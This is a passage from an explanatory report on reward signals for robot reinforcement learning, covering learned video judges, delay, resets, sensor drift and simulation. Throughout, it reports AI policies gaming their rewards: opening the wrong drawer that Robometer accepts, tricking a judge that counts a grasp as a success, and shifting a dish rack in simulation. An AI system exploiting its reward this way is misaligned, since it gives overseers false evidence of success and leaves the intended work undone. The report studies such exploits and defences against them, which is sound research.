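In simulation, training on the true position raised success by 13.9 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 1.6, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 points and wrong-object failures by 10.9, and both rose in all five runs. Training on RoboReward 8B raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6.

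On the real robot, the gap in wrong-object failures between the two rewards was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. These trials show that a bad habit learned in simulation carries over to a real cabinet, but not what would happen if the robot trained on the real cabinet with Robometer as its reward.

### Why the usual checks passed

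A team would normally check that its judge distinguishes successes from failures and that the success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks, with an AUROC of 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-object failures, the AUROC was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. The starting policy had 424 failures, of which 72 (17%) were wrong-object failures:

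overall AUROC = 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

In most of the other 352 failures, the robot made little progress, and Robometer easily scored these below the successes. Including these easy cases made it harder to notice Robometer's weakness on the kind of failure that training would make more common.

To find the cause, the researchers rescored a set of recordings with different instructions. With "open the top drawer", recordings of the robot opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while recordings of it opening the top drawer averaged only 0.60. With "pick up the cup", every kind of recording scored about 0.01. Robometer's scores therefore reflected whether the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer.

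The success rate rose because the policy was getting better at opening drawers in general. It rose slightly less than it did with the true reward, but a team that needs Robometer has no true reward for comparison.

### Which outcomes become more common

When training penalises a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour, a standard result gives the probability of each possible attempt under the best policy:

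new probability ∝ initial probability × e^(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. β (beta) is the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 20% of attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 15% and achieves nothing in 65%. A judge gives these outcomes scores of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.20. With β = 0.5:

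success: 0.20 × e^(0.65/0.5) = 0.734

wrong drawer: 0.15 × e^(0.60/0.5) = 0.498

nothing: 0.65 × e^(0.20/0.5) = 0.970

Dividing each number by their total, 2.202, gives 33% success, 23% wrong drawer and 44% nothing. Success and wrong-drawer failures have both become more common, even though the judge scores success higher, because both score above the average of 0.35. Both replace attempts that achieved nothing. Under weak optimisation, any outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average over all attempts.

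Stronger optimisation makes small differences at the top of the scale matter more. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller values of β and for a judge that scores the wrong drawer 0.70 instead of 0.60.

| | Before training | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong drawer scores 0.60** | | | | |
| Success | 20% | 33% | 67% | 94% |
| Wrong drawer | 15% | 23% | 31% | 6% |
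| **Wrong drawer scores 0.70** | | | | |
| Success | 20% | 32% | 44% | 10% |
| Wrong drawer | 15% | 26% | 54% | 90% |

With the first judge, wrong-drawer failures rise and then nearly disappear, while with the second, success rises and then collapses. The two success rates are almost identical early in training (33% and 32%), so a rising success rate is poor evidence that training will end well.

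Luo and colleagues observed the collapse in a simpler experiment, in which training could only choose which of 24 fixed random-number sequences to feed into the policy. In one run with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. Across 26 such settings, the formula's predicted changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes. The formula is less exact when training can alter the whole policy, because it only reweights behaviors the robot already has. For the main drawer experiment, it predicted a rise of 7.2 points, compared with a measured rise of 10.2 over all eight Robometer runs, including three repeats.

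### Why a positive J was not enough

In the analysis of random errors, bad attempts become rarer whenever Youden's index (J) is above 0. Failures as a whole did become rarer here, falling from 82.8% to 72.6% of attempts. But the analysis assumes that all failures are equally likely to pass the check.

Robometer's developers suggest ending an episode as a success when the model's success probability exceeds 0.6. On 4,464 drawer attempts by various policies, this test accepted 73.4% of successes, 89.4% of wrong-object failures and 1.6% of other failures. J can then be worked out separately for each kind of failure:

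J against other failures = 0.734 − 0.016 ≈ 0.72

J against wrong-object failures = 0.734 − 0.894 = −0.16

The overall J lies between these values and depends on the mix of failures. If the same acceptance rates apply, J is about 0.57 for the starting policy's failures and 0.42 for those of the Robometer-trained policies, even though the judge is the same. A forecaster should therefore ask for the false positive rate on each plausible kind of failure, especially those that look like success.

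### Predicting an exploit before training

The reweighting rule needs only attempts by the untrained policy, so Luo and colleagues could use it to make predictions. In a second simulated task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The untrained policy chose a cube mostly by its position. Stacking the decoy was therefore the alternative to stacking the red cube, and the relevant comparison was between the scores for those two outcomes.

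Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube that was. The researchers predicted that training on these scores would increase wrong stacks when a similar red decoy stood in that position, but not in two other arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% with the decoy in that position and fell from 18% to zero in the other arrangements. Training on true success eliminated wrong stacks even with the decoy in that position, so the task was learnable.

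A team can run the same check before training its own robot. It records some attempts by the starting policy, has people or a simulator label the kind of failure, and scores the recordings with the judge. If one kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it would replace, training will probably make it more common. The researchers' predictions were right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. The check needed 120 to 512 labelled attempts, a small fraction of the 5,040 in one training run. On the real robot's videos, wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have flagged them too. It can't flag failures that nobody has thought to label or that first appear during training.

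### When success never comes

The policy in the drawer experiment at least improved. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* describes a worse case in Assemble-Nut, a simulated task in which an arm has to fit a nut onto a peg. The only reward came from a general vision-language model used to judge whether the robot had succeeded. Across five runs, the predicted reward rose, but the policies never actually completed the task. The model often classified attempts as successful while the robot was still picking up the nut.

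The formula helps explain how this can happen. An outcome whose initial probability is close to zero stays rare under moderate optimisation, even if it scores very highly. Picking up a nut is much easier than fitting it, so a judge that rewards both gives the policy little incentive to learn the fitting. Unlike the wrong-drawer problem, this one is easy to detect, because a person who watched a few dozen attempts would see no successes, whereas someone who looked only at the reward curve would think the policy was succeeding.

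### Rescoring an edited scene

Reducing the amount of optimisation doesn't solve the problem. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-object failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point. Editing the images that Robometer received worked better. After each simulated attempt, a program returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original position, rendered the images again and ran Robometer on them again. A robot that had wrongly opened only the upper drawer was therefore scored on images of an unopened cabinet.

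Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on the true drawer position. On the real robot, wrong-object failures were 10.8%, compared with 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training. In the stacking arrangement that Robometer had made worse, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the scene again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the repositioning.

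A simpler rule gave no reward if any other object moved more than 1 mm. The starting policy had nudged another drawer by more than that in 85 of its 88 successful attempts, and training on the rule cut successes from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts.

Rescoring needs a simulator that can restore objects exactly, so it doesn't work directly on real video. It also can't correct mistakes about the named object, such as accepting a middle drawer that is only half open. By design, it hides side effects. If the robot knocks over a vase while opening the correct drawer, the program stands the vase up again before Robometer scores the scene.

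### Demonstrations and confidence gates

Another remedy uses demonstrations to find a judge's mistakes. The method in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* cuts a few successful demonstrations short at every possible point, which produces many clips of an unfinished task. A second model then rewrites the judge's instruction until the judge stops accepting these clips as successes. The method weights avoiding false positives 100 times as heavily as recognising successes.

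On a simulated task of moving a can, three demonstrations cut the false positive rate from 26.1% to 0%, but also cut the true positive rate from 100% to 68.8%. J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, therefore fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.69, but policies trained with the new instruction succeeded more often. Training can push a policy toward failures that the judge accepts, whereas missed successes mostly slow learning, at least if the judge doesn't always miss the same kind of success.

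The 0% is limited evidence because it was measured on the same three demonstrations that the method used for tuning. All the clips also come from successful attempts, so none shows the robot moving the wrong can or crushing the target can. The researchers warn that the instruction may work only with the lighting and camera view in the demonstrations.

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the robot's recent movements with short clips from a single successful demonstration and uses the best match to estimate the robot's progress. The robot earns a reward only if it has got further than before and the match is close enough (a confidence gate). If the match is poor, the progress estimate doesn't change.

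With the gate, the failed attempt in one pair of cloth-folding recordings earned half as much reward as the successful one. Without the gate, the failed attempt earned about 1.9 times as much as the successful one. In tests on real robots after 90 practice episodes, policies trained this way folded clothes in 25 of 30 attempts, compared with 9 for Robometer and 7 for a simple success-or-failure reward. When the task was handing an object from one arm to the other, the scores were 23, 5 and 14, so Robometer's detailed feedback was worse than the success-or-failure reward. These comparisons test the whole method rather than the gate alone.

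A confidence gate blocks low-confidence errors but not high-confidence ones. A fold that looks right from above can match the demonstration closely even if the layer underneath is crumpled. The gate may also reject a good method that the demonstration didn't show. Yang and colleagues suggest adding depth or touch sensing to capture details that colour images don't show.

### Real failures and a second check

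*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) argues that video judges overrate bad behaviour because their training data contain too few real failures. It compares three judges' rankings of real robot attempts with people's rankings. The judges ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly for picking and placing, but only 52% to 62% for using tools, where guessing would get 50%. In one recording, the robot knocked a lid into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three judges kept raising its score. Showing one of the judges videos of real failures reduced its serious false positives. This helps with kinds of failure that have been recorded, but a robot trained on the judge's scores may fail in other ways.

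A second check can block failures that the first one accepts. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 drawer attempts, using outcomes from the simulator as labels. They multiplied its estimated probability of success by Robometer's score, so an attempt had to do well on both to earn a high reward. From a different starting policy, training with Robometer alone raised wrong-object failures by 3.8 points and success by 8.4. With the combined reward, wrong-object failures fell by 0.6 points and success rose by 15.5. The classifier alone did equally well, which suggests that a few hundred labels for the right task can be more useful than a general reward model.

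The classifier still relied on cameras, so it could share some of Robometer's blind spots. A position sensor on the middle drawer would be more independent, but it wouldn't detect whether the robot had also opened the other drawer. The training runs that used the middle drawer's true position show roughly what such a sensor could achieve.

### Auditing the trained policy

Any of these remedies can miss an exploit, so an audit of the trained policy's attempts is still necessary. It should record how the robot failed as well as how often. In the drawer experiment, wrong-object failures rose from about 14% to 25% of attempts. Detecting that rise by the standard used earlier for comparing policies takes about 200 attempts before training and 200 after. Labelling these attempts at 10 seconds each takes a little over an hour.

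Smaller audits can easily miss this exploitation. In an earlier real-robot test by Luo and colleagues, wrong-object failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5%, but with only 40 trials per policy, the increase could have been due to chance.

The auditors need better information than the judge had. If the people in the 2017 experiment had audited the grasping policy from the same camera angle, they would have approved the same false grasps. Auditors also find an exploit only after the robot has learned it, and by then the behaviour could have damaged equipment.

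### Can training exploit a direct sensor?

Training can exploit systematic measurement error even if the sensor works perfectly. *Specification gaming* (DeepMind, 2020) describes a task in which a robot was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Part of the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, which was measured exactly but could be high without the blocks being stacked. A comment under the article explains that turning the red block upside down was an easier way to earn this reward than stacking it.

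Dharna and colleagues retell an older case of an exploit on real hardware. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to build a circuit that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal. They measured the output electrically, with no camera or learned judge. One circuit got a nearly perfect score without producing a stable signal of its own. It acted as a radio receiver, amplifying waves from nearby computers that happened to look steady during the 2-millisecond measurement. A longer measurement would probably have shown that the signal was not steady.

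A useful check on a robot task's reward signal is to look for the easiest way to produce the sensor reading without doing the task. A robot meant to pour 200 g of water could instead press on the scale until it reads 200 g. Reading the scale only after the arm has moved away would prevent this. A metal gripper might set off a continuity tester by bridging two contacts, but imitating the data that a working USB device sends would be much harder. Direct sensors usually allow fewer such shortcuts than a camera does, and an engineer can often list and block them before training starts.

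## How delay, resets and drift limit real-world training

A success check with low error rates can still be hard to train on if its results come too late or the robot can't make enough attempts. In robot learning, "delay" can mean at least four things, and only some of them are problems with the reward.

| Delay | Example | Is it a reward problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Control latency: the time from observing to moving | The policy takes 100 ms to choose a movement, and the target has moved by then | No. The reward can be perfect |
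| Late reward within an episode | A camera program reports a dropped cup two seconds after the drop | Partly. The algorithm has to work out which movement caused the drop |
| Label delay: the time taken to judge a finished result | A person reviews yesterday's recordings this morning | Yes, but more staff or a faster program can shorten it |
| Outcome delay: the time before the result exists | Glue takes a day to set | Yes, and a better check can't shorten it |

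### Slow policies and late rewards

Control latency has grown with the size of robot policies. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALAGBENCH*, measured its effect on simulated arms handling moving objects. When one vision-language-action model (VLA) had to set a bowl on a plate moving at 10 cm per second, it succeeded in 71.5% of attempts with no latency and 40.5% with 100 ms. Its success rate at picking up a bowl from a moving cabinet fell less, from 86.5% to 74%. When the targets were almost still, even 200 ms lowered success by only a few percentage points. At 10 cm per second, the plate moves 2 cm in 200 ms, and the bowl has to land within about 3 cm of the plate's centre. A perfect reward signal would record these failures correctly but would not prevent them.

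Latency also interferes with learning. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the robot chooses each movement based on what it observes at that moment. If the policy chose the movement from an older image, the algorithm credits it to the wrong situation. In *Learning to Act While Waiting*, Zhu, Khalil and colleagues (2026) gave the learning part of the policy two extra inputs: the movements the robot had already committed to, and a newer image. On three real tasks, including plugging in a power connector and putting a shoe in a bag, success rose from about 40% to nearly 100% in 100 to 125 episodes. Without these inputs, a standard method struggled to reach 80% on two of the tasks in the same time.

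Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, added a small, fast network that corrects the VLA's planned movements just before the robot makes them. They tested it on four tasks with moving objects, such as balancing a ball on a plate and kicking a ball past a moving defender. The latency was 67 ms on one task and about 167 ms on the others. With at most ten minutes of robot data per task, average success rose from 42% to 97%.

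Short programs computed the rewards in this experiment from the robot's own sensor readings. For picking a block off a turntable, the program required the gripper to be partly closed and above a set height for five consecutive steps. As described, this check might also have accepted an empty gripper, but the trained policy succeeded in all 30 tests while a person watched, so it evidently hadn't learned to exploit this. Delays of up to a sixth of a second now look like an engineering problem with known solutions, so they are a weak reason to doubt that a task can have a reliable reward.

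An older experiment found that late rewards generally did less harm than late observations or actions. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested two algorithms on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The researchers delayed observations or actions by up to 20 steps and rewards by up to 100, and trained for 30,000 episodes each time. On the simpler tasks, performance dropped significantly only when the reward delay reached about 100 steps.

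The humanoid's performance declined quickly as the reward delay grew. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest that an algorithm can still trace a late reward to the action that earned it if the task is simple enough. The humanoid has 21 controls and the cart has one, so many more combinations of the humanoid's movements could explain a given reward.

The algorithms in this experiment weren't given the length of the reward delay. A real robot team usually knows it, because its software timestamps every image. If a program takes 150 ms to detect that the robot has dropped a cup, it can assign the penalty to the moment of the drop. This doesn't help when a poor grip ten seconds earlier caused the drop. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention RUDDER, an algorithm that spreads a late reward back over the steps that led to it without changing which policy is best. Physical Intelligence used value predictions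 in Recap for a similar purpose.

### What theory predicts about late verdicts

Much of the theory of late verdicts concerns bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of K actions and finds out the loss only for the action it chose. Its regret is the extra loss it suffers compared with always following the best of N candidate policies. Levy, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation*, prove that over T rounds an algorithm can keep the expected regret within a constant multiple of:

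√(KT log N) + √(D log N)

D is the total delay, found by adding up how many rounds each verdict took to arrive. Levy and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. D is zero when verdicts are instant, so delay adds a separate term instead of multiplying the existing one.

If every verdict arrives d rounds late, then D = dT, and the cost of delay relative to the cost of ordinary learning is:

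√(dT log N) / √(KT log N) = √(d / K)

With ten actions, a delay of one round adds about 32% to the bound, a delay of ten rounds doubles it, and a delay of 1,000 rounds makes it 11 times as large. So a constant delay begins to matter once the delay in rounds nears the number of actions. This makes sense because a learner has to try every action before it can favour one, and it can do that while waiting for the first feedback.

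A single missing verdict can add a great deal to the total delay, D, without doing much harm. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) describes earlier work that handles this by skipping rounds with excessive delays. A robotics team can do the same by dropping an episode whose verdict was lost instead of holding up training for it.

*Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) extended the theory to tasks with multi-step episodes. The result of each episode arrives only after some number of later episodes, which describes label delay and outcome delay well. When the learner eventually sees the cost of every possible action, its regret grows roughly with the square root of the sum of the number of episodes and the total delay. *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback*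 (2022) achieves the same rate when the learner sees only the costs of the actions it took.

These formulas don't give usable numbers for a robot. A policy that turns camera images into continuous movements has no short list of choices, so K has no obvious value. The bounds also allow for losses that change in the worst possible way, whereas glue sets in much the same way every day. When losses follow a fixed random pattern, delay does much less harm. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) cites a result in which a constant delay adds a penalty that hardly grows with the number of rounds.

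Delay could be more harmful when the learner uses a neural network. Levy and colleagues show that if a learner relies on a general prediction model, a delay of a single round can stop it from learning at all. They avoid this by requiring the model to be stable, meaning its predictions change little between updates. Their counterexample is deliberately extreme, and results on robots are more encouraging. Amin and colleagues, for example, collected several hundred episodes before each retraining, so early verdicts in a batch didn't affect the policy until hundreds of episodes later, and the robots still improved.

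The comparison that the theory suggests does carry over. A forecaster should estimate how many episodes the robots will run before a verdict arrives and compare this with the number they need to learn the task.

### A trial budget

The number of episodes depends on how long each part of the cycle takes:

episodes per hour = 3,600 / (attempt + reset + check)

The times are in seconds. Suppose an attempt takes 20 seconds and so does a reset.

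| Arrangement | Seconds per episode | Episodes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check, 0.15 s | 40.15 | 90 |
| Human check, 10 s, while the robot waits | 50 | 72 |
| Automatic check, and a reset of only 5 s | 25.15 | 143 |
| Automatic check, and no reset needed | 20.15 | 179 |

Replacing the person with a fast program raises the rate by a quarter, and eliminating the reset as well then doubles it. The person's 10 seconds lower the rate only if the robot has to wait for the verdict. If somebody labels the recordings later, or judges the result while the robot resets the scene, the rate returns to about 90 attempts an hour.

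At 90 episodes an hour, the 100 to 125 episodes that Zhu and colleagues needed would take less than an hour and a half to run. Label delay is therefore rarely a serious obstacle for a single task. Even if labels arrive a day late, a team can train in daily batches.

Outcome delay is harder to deal with. Suppose the robot glues two parts together and the joint takes 24 hours to test. Eight robots working without a break would run about 17,000 episodes before the first result:

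8 robots × 24 hours × 89.7 episodes per hour ≈ 17,200

That is far more than most of the real-robot experiments described so far used in total. The policy would have learned nothing from any of the 17,000 joints, and the team would have to store them all.

Working in rounds would be more sensible. The eight robots could make 300 joints in about 25 minutes, wait a day for the results, retrain and start again. Four rounds would take a little over four days. The robots would spend less than 2% of that time on the task, but they could practise something else while the glue sets. If a few hundred episodes per round are enough, a one-day delay in results is only an inconvenience.

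Much longer delays cap the number of training rounds. If a fence-painting robot is judged on whether the paint survives six months outdoors, only four rounds fit between December 2026 and the end of 2028. Buying more robots would make each round larger but wouldn't let the team correct its mistakes any sooner. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) note in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that some real systems, such as drug therapies, have reward horizons of months.

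### Judging slow outcomes early

A team can avoid the wait by basing the reward on an early measurement that predicts the outcome. For the glued joint, a camera could check whether the bead of glue is complete before the robot closes the joint. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a similar approach for systems that recommend content, where the final result may take weeks but users give earlier signals.

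The calculation has two parts. Old joints show how often each kind of bead leads to a joint that holds, and new attempts show how often the current policy produces each kind of bead:

chance of holding = share of full beads × 0.95 + share of thin beads × 0.40

Here 95% of old joints with a full bead held, compared with 40% of those with a thin one. If the policy lays a full bead in 80% of attempts, the predicted success rate is 84%. If practice raises the share of full beads to 98%, the predicted rate becomes about 94%. The team gets this estimate within seconds of each attempt, and only the two percentages from old joints depend on the slow test.

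The early reward is a less valid measure of success, because the estimate holds only if the robot affects the joint solely through the bead. Suppose the policy learns to save time by no longer wiping dust off the surface first. The beads would look as good as before and the early reward would stay high, but the share of full beads that hold might fall from 95% to 70%. Because of this specification gap, the true success rate would be at most about 70%, while the early signal would still predict 94%.

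The team can still use slow results to catch this. It could set aside 100 joints a day from the current policy and test them after 24 hours. If the share of full beads that hold had dropped to 70%, the sample would almost certainly show it the next day, and the team could add a check for dust. When the outcome takes one day, the team can correct the proxy this way hundreds of times a year. For the painted fence, a proxy that goes wrong could mislead the training for six months before anybody noticed, so a forecaster should trust it much less unless there is long experience of how it relates to the outcome.

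### Automatic resets

In the trial budget, a reset takes as long as an attempt, but in real projects it can take longer. Resets and other overhead took up most of Physical Intelligence's session with the Ethernet connector. Dong and colleagues used ten minutes of data per task, which excludes the time between attempts. Nobody corrected their robot during training, but a person had to reset the scene in some tasks, and the researchers name this as a limitation.

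Some tasks practically reset themselves, like the bin grasping and rally driving described earlier. Others need a mechanism, such as a spring that closes a drawer, or a second program or policy that undoes the task. ENPIRE's coding agents write reset programs as well as success checks. But cutting a zip tie or juicing an orange can't be undone, so practising these tasks requires new material and a way to load it.

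An automatic reset also has to be very reliable. Suppose a reset works 95% of the time and a person has to help whenever it fails. At 90 episodes an hour, one robot needs help four or five times an hour, and eight robots need it 36 times an hour. For one robot to have an even chance of running for 12 hours without help, its reset could fail only about once in 1,500 attempts, which is a stricter requirement than most people would place on the policy itself.

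Retries make this much easier. If a program can detect a failed reset and the robot can try up to three times, the failure rate falls from 5% to 0.0125%, or one in 8,000, assuming the errors are independent. They are unlikely to be, since a drawer that jams once will probably jam again, but retries should still help a lot. They require a second check to verify the starting state.

An undetected reset failure can also corrupt the reward. If the drawer is still open when the next episode begins, a check on the final state will reward the robot even if it does nothing. A simple precaution is to run the same check at the start of each episode and discard the episode if it passes.

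### Wear and drift

Over days of practice, a robot's gripper pads wear smooth, its joints loosen and its cameras shift slightly. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that physical systems usually don't measure the wear on their own motors and joints. In the learning algorithm's data, the world seems to change gradually, because the same movement no longer has the same effect.

The success check can drift too. If it uses motor current to confirm that a pin has met resistance, extra friction in a worn joint may register as that resistance. If it compares the gripper's opening with a fixed threshold, worn pads could make it miss thin objects. Error rates measured before training may therefore be wrong a week later, even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit the check. Repeating a small audit every few days, on attempts from a fixed policy, would separate changes in the sensor from changes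 in the robot's behaviour.

Sensor drift can mislead training in less obvious ways. In the ball-balancing task, Dong and colleagues found that the arm's height reading drifted steadily during each episode, so it tracked elapsed time. They removed it from the inputs to the critic, the network that predicts future reward, because the critic might otherwise have based its predictions on elapsed time instead of the ball's position.

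### Humanoid's KinetIQ Ascend

Humanoid, a London robot maker, has described training robots on industrial tasks around the clock, where all of these problems arise together. Its *KinetIQ Ascend* system, introduced in June 2026, improves VLAs through practice on real two-armed robots. The policies start from human demonstrations. A computer on each robot runs the policy, while a separate server trains it and sends back updated versions.

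The reward is simple:

reward = task success + α × recoverable error

The robot earns a binary success reward only for completing the task. A second term, weighted by α, penalises mistakes that the system can detect easily, such as a missed grasp. Speed earns no extra reward because the discount factor already favours quick successes. Humanoid argues that more detailed rewards take too much work for each task and give the policy more to exploit.

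To limit wear, the system also monitors the force and twist at the robot's wrist. If the force passes a safe limit, a program stops the robot, ends the episode and replays the latest commands in reverse to pull the arm back. A stopped attempt loses its chance of the success reward, so training discourages large forces without a separate reward for gentle handling. Humanoid reports that these stops became less frequent during training.

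To make the robots faster, the company raised the rate at which they carried out planned movements from 60 steps a second to 75 and then 90. In one run, the first increase cut the average reward from about 0.8 to about 0.4, and practice at the new speed restored it.

| Task | Robot time | Success rate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving steel bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor | About 5 days | 60% to 67% of grasps | 291 to 412 rings an hour |
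| Picking a bottle from a cluttered tote (a storage box) and handing it to a person | About 3 days | 80% to 98% | 85% more handovers an hour |
| Lifting a tote with both arms | About 4 days | 77.6% to 98.9% | 122 to 279 totes an hour |

Failures fell tenfold in the handover task and about twentyfold in tote handling. With the bearing rings, nearly all of the gain came from shortening the average cycle from 27.2 to 19.5 seconds. The company trained only the grasping part of that task, and the robot could still do the rest. Practice on bottles also raised output by 40% for snack cans and 13% for soft bags.

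The tote figures seem to leave out resets. Episodes lasted 22.9 seconds on average before training, and an unbroken series of them with 77.6% success would give exactly the reported output:

3,600 / 22.9 × 0.776 ≈ 122

If someone needed 20 seconds to put each tote back, output would rise by about two-thirds, from 65 to about 109 an hour, instead of more than doubling. On a production line, new totes may keep arriving, in which case the company's figures apply. The lower figures would be more realistic for planning a training run.

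#### A gain that disappeared

In one failed training run described in KinetIQ Ascend, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to about 0.75 because the task had become easier, not because the policy had improved. In about 10% of episodes, the robot used a frozen copy of an earlier policy, such as the one from before training, and the reward in those episodes rose just as much. Humanoid measures all its reported gains against a frozen policy running over the same period.

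This precaution takes a tenth of the practice time. At 90 episodes an hour, one robot would produce about 215 comparison episodes a day, enough to estimate the difference between the two policies to within about 7 percentage points. A day of data would therefore show whether a 15-point rise like the one in the failed run was real. Without the comparison, a team could easily spend a week on training that does nothing, or abandon training that works because worn hardware is hiding the improvement.

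Comparing the policy being trained against a frozen one also corrects for some drift in the success check, since a check that becomes more lenient will usually raise both scores. But the comparison can't reveal reward hacking. If the policy being trained learns to fail in a way that the check counts as success, only its score will rise, and this will look like real improvement.

Long training also caused unexpected drift in the policy itself. The VLA plans two seconds ahead, and the start of each new plan is supposed to repeat the movements the robot has already committed to. The reward didn't depend on this consistency, so training gradually eroded it, and joints not needed for the task, such as those in the idle arm, began to wander. Unless corrected, this eventually made training break down. Humanoid fixed the problem by adding a term to the training objective that penalises mismatches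 between the plans.

#### Who judged success?

Humanoid doesn't disclose who or what judged whether an attempt had succeeded. Its technical account says that grasping the bearing rings "admits an automated reward", but doesn't name a sensor or program. In the handover task, one kind of failure is the robot reporting a pick that it didn't make, so the test results must have depended on something other than the robot's own report, possibly the person receiving the bottle. Humanoid gives no indication of how tote handling was judged. Its shorter announcement and The Robot Report's *Humanoid says KinetIQ Ascend reinforcement learning approaches human-level dexterity* (2026) don't name a judge either.

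For robots at customer sites, the company plans to count a supervisor's intervention as a failure. This would provide a reward with little extra effort, but like the takeovers in driving, it would partly measure how cautious the supervisor is.

The missing information matters little for estimating how much tote handling improved, unless the policy learned to exploit the judge. It matters more for estimating how reliable the robot is now. If the judge misclassified 1% of successes and 1% of failures, a measured success rate of 98.9% corresponds to a true rate of about 99.9%, which is the company's target. If it recognised every success but accepted half of all failures as successes, the true rate would be 97.8%, and the robot would fail about 20 times as often as the target allows.

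## Taking the reward from a simulator or a learned world model

A simulator avoids most of the problems of measuring success on a real robot. It supplies privileged state, restores a starting state instantly and has no joints to wear out. A team can therefore train a policy on simulated attempts with a ground-truth reward and then move the policy to a real robot. However, the reward is exact only about the simulated world. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, defines the gap between the two worlds by what each movement leads to:

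next state in the simulator = f_sim(state, movement, physical settings)

next state in reality = f_real(state, movement)

The physical settings include quantities such as mass. If the two functions differ, the same movement can succeed in the simulator and fail on the robot.

### From a real table to a simulator and back

Yu and colleagues, whose light bulb task came up earlier, used this route to improve a robot hand on eight tasks:

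1. A person steered the real hand through 90 to 170 demonstrations of each task, and the team trained a base policy on them.
2. The team scanned the real objects with a phone app and arranged the scans in a simulator to match the real table.
3. They wrote each success condition as a program that reads the simulator's exact state. For pushing a ball into a goal, the ball has to end up inside a box measuring 14 by 6 by 7 cm.
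4. They varied the size, mass, friction and starting position of the objects, so that the policy couldn't rely on one set of values.
5. The policy practised in up to 4,096 copies of the scene at once, with the success condition as its main reward.
6. The team ran the improved policy on the real robot without further training.

The policy received only what the real robot can sense, which was its joint positions and a set of 3D points from a depth camera. The reward program and the critic network could use privileged state, because the robot needs neither after training.

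Yu and colleagues' method, SCORE, also restricts what the policy can learn. The base policy turns random numbers into movements, and SCORE trains a small network to choose those numbers and slightly correct the resulting movements. The robot therefore stays close to movements that the base policy could already produce. The table compares this approach with less restricted training. Results are averaged over the eight tasks, with 8 to 24 real trials per task.

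| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only (the base policy) | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| Practice with no restriction | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| Practice with a penalty for leaving the demonstrated behaviour | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Practice that adds only small corrections | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| SCORE | 76.2% | 89.9% |

Unrestricted practice made the real robot perform worse. In the ball task, the resulting policy succeeded in 91% of simulated attempts but only 3 of 15 real ones. It had learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball, which worked only with the way the simulator modeled contact. The reward correctly recorded that the simulated ball was in the goal, but this was weak evidence that a real ball would end up there.

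The dish rack task failed for a different reason, which was that its success condition could be met without putting the plate in the rack. The policy trained with a penalty learned to do this in simulation by shifting the rack far enough. It scored 67.5% there but failed all 20 real trials. More accurate physics wouldn't have fixed the success condition.

A simulated success rate can also be too low. The base policy did much better in reality than in simulation, because the simulated scenes varied more than the real ones. It ranked last by a wide margin in simulation, but on the real robot it beat two of the four trained policies.

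### FetchMan

Scanning every workplace would be slow, so some teams generate many varied scenes and hope that the real one will be similar enough. In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk up to a bowl and pick it up in rooms it had never seen. The simulated rooms came from MolmoSpaces, a library of more than 230,000 indoor scenes, according to The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation*.

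A scripted program with access to exact positions first produced 150,000 demonstrations in about as many scenes, or roughly 650 hours of robot experience, using about 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. Policies that imitated the demonstrations stopped improving after 50,000 examples, when they succeeded 67% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a single sparse reward, 1 for fetching the bowl and 0 otherwise, raised this to 83% in simulation. On the real robot, success rose from 17 of 30 trials (56.7%) to 22 of 30 (73.3%). With so few trials, the real gain could be luck, although the simulated one probably isn't.

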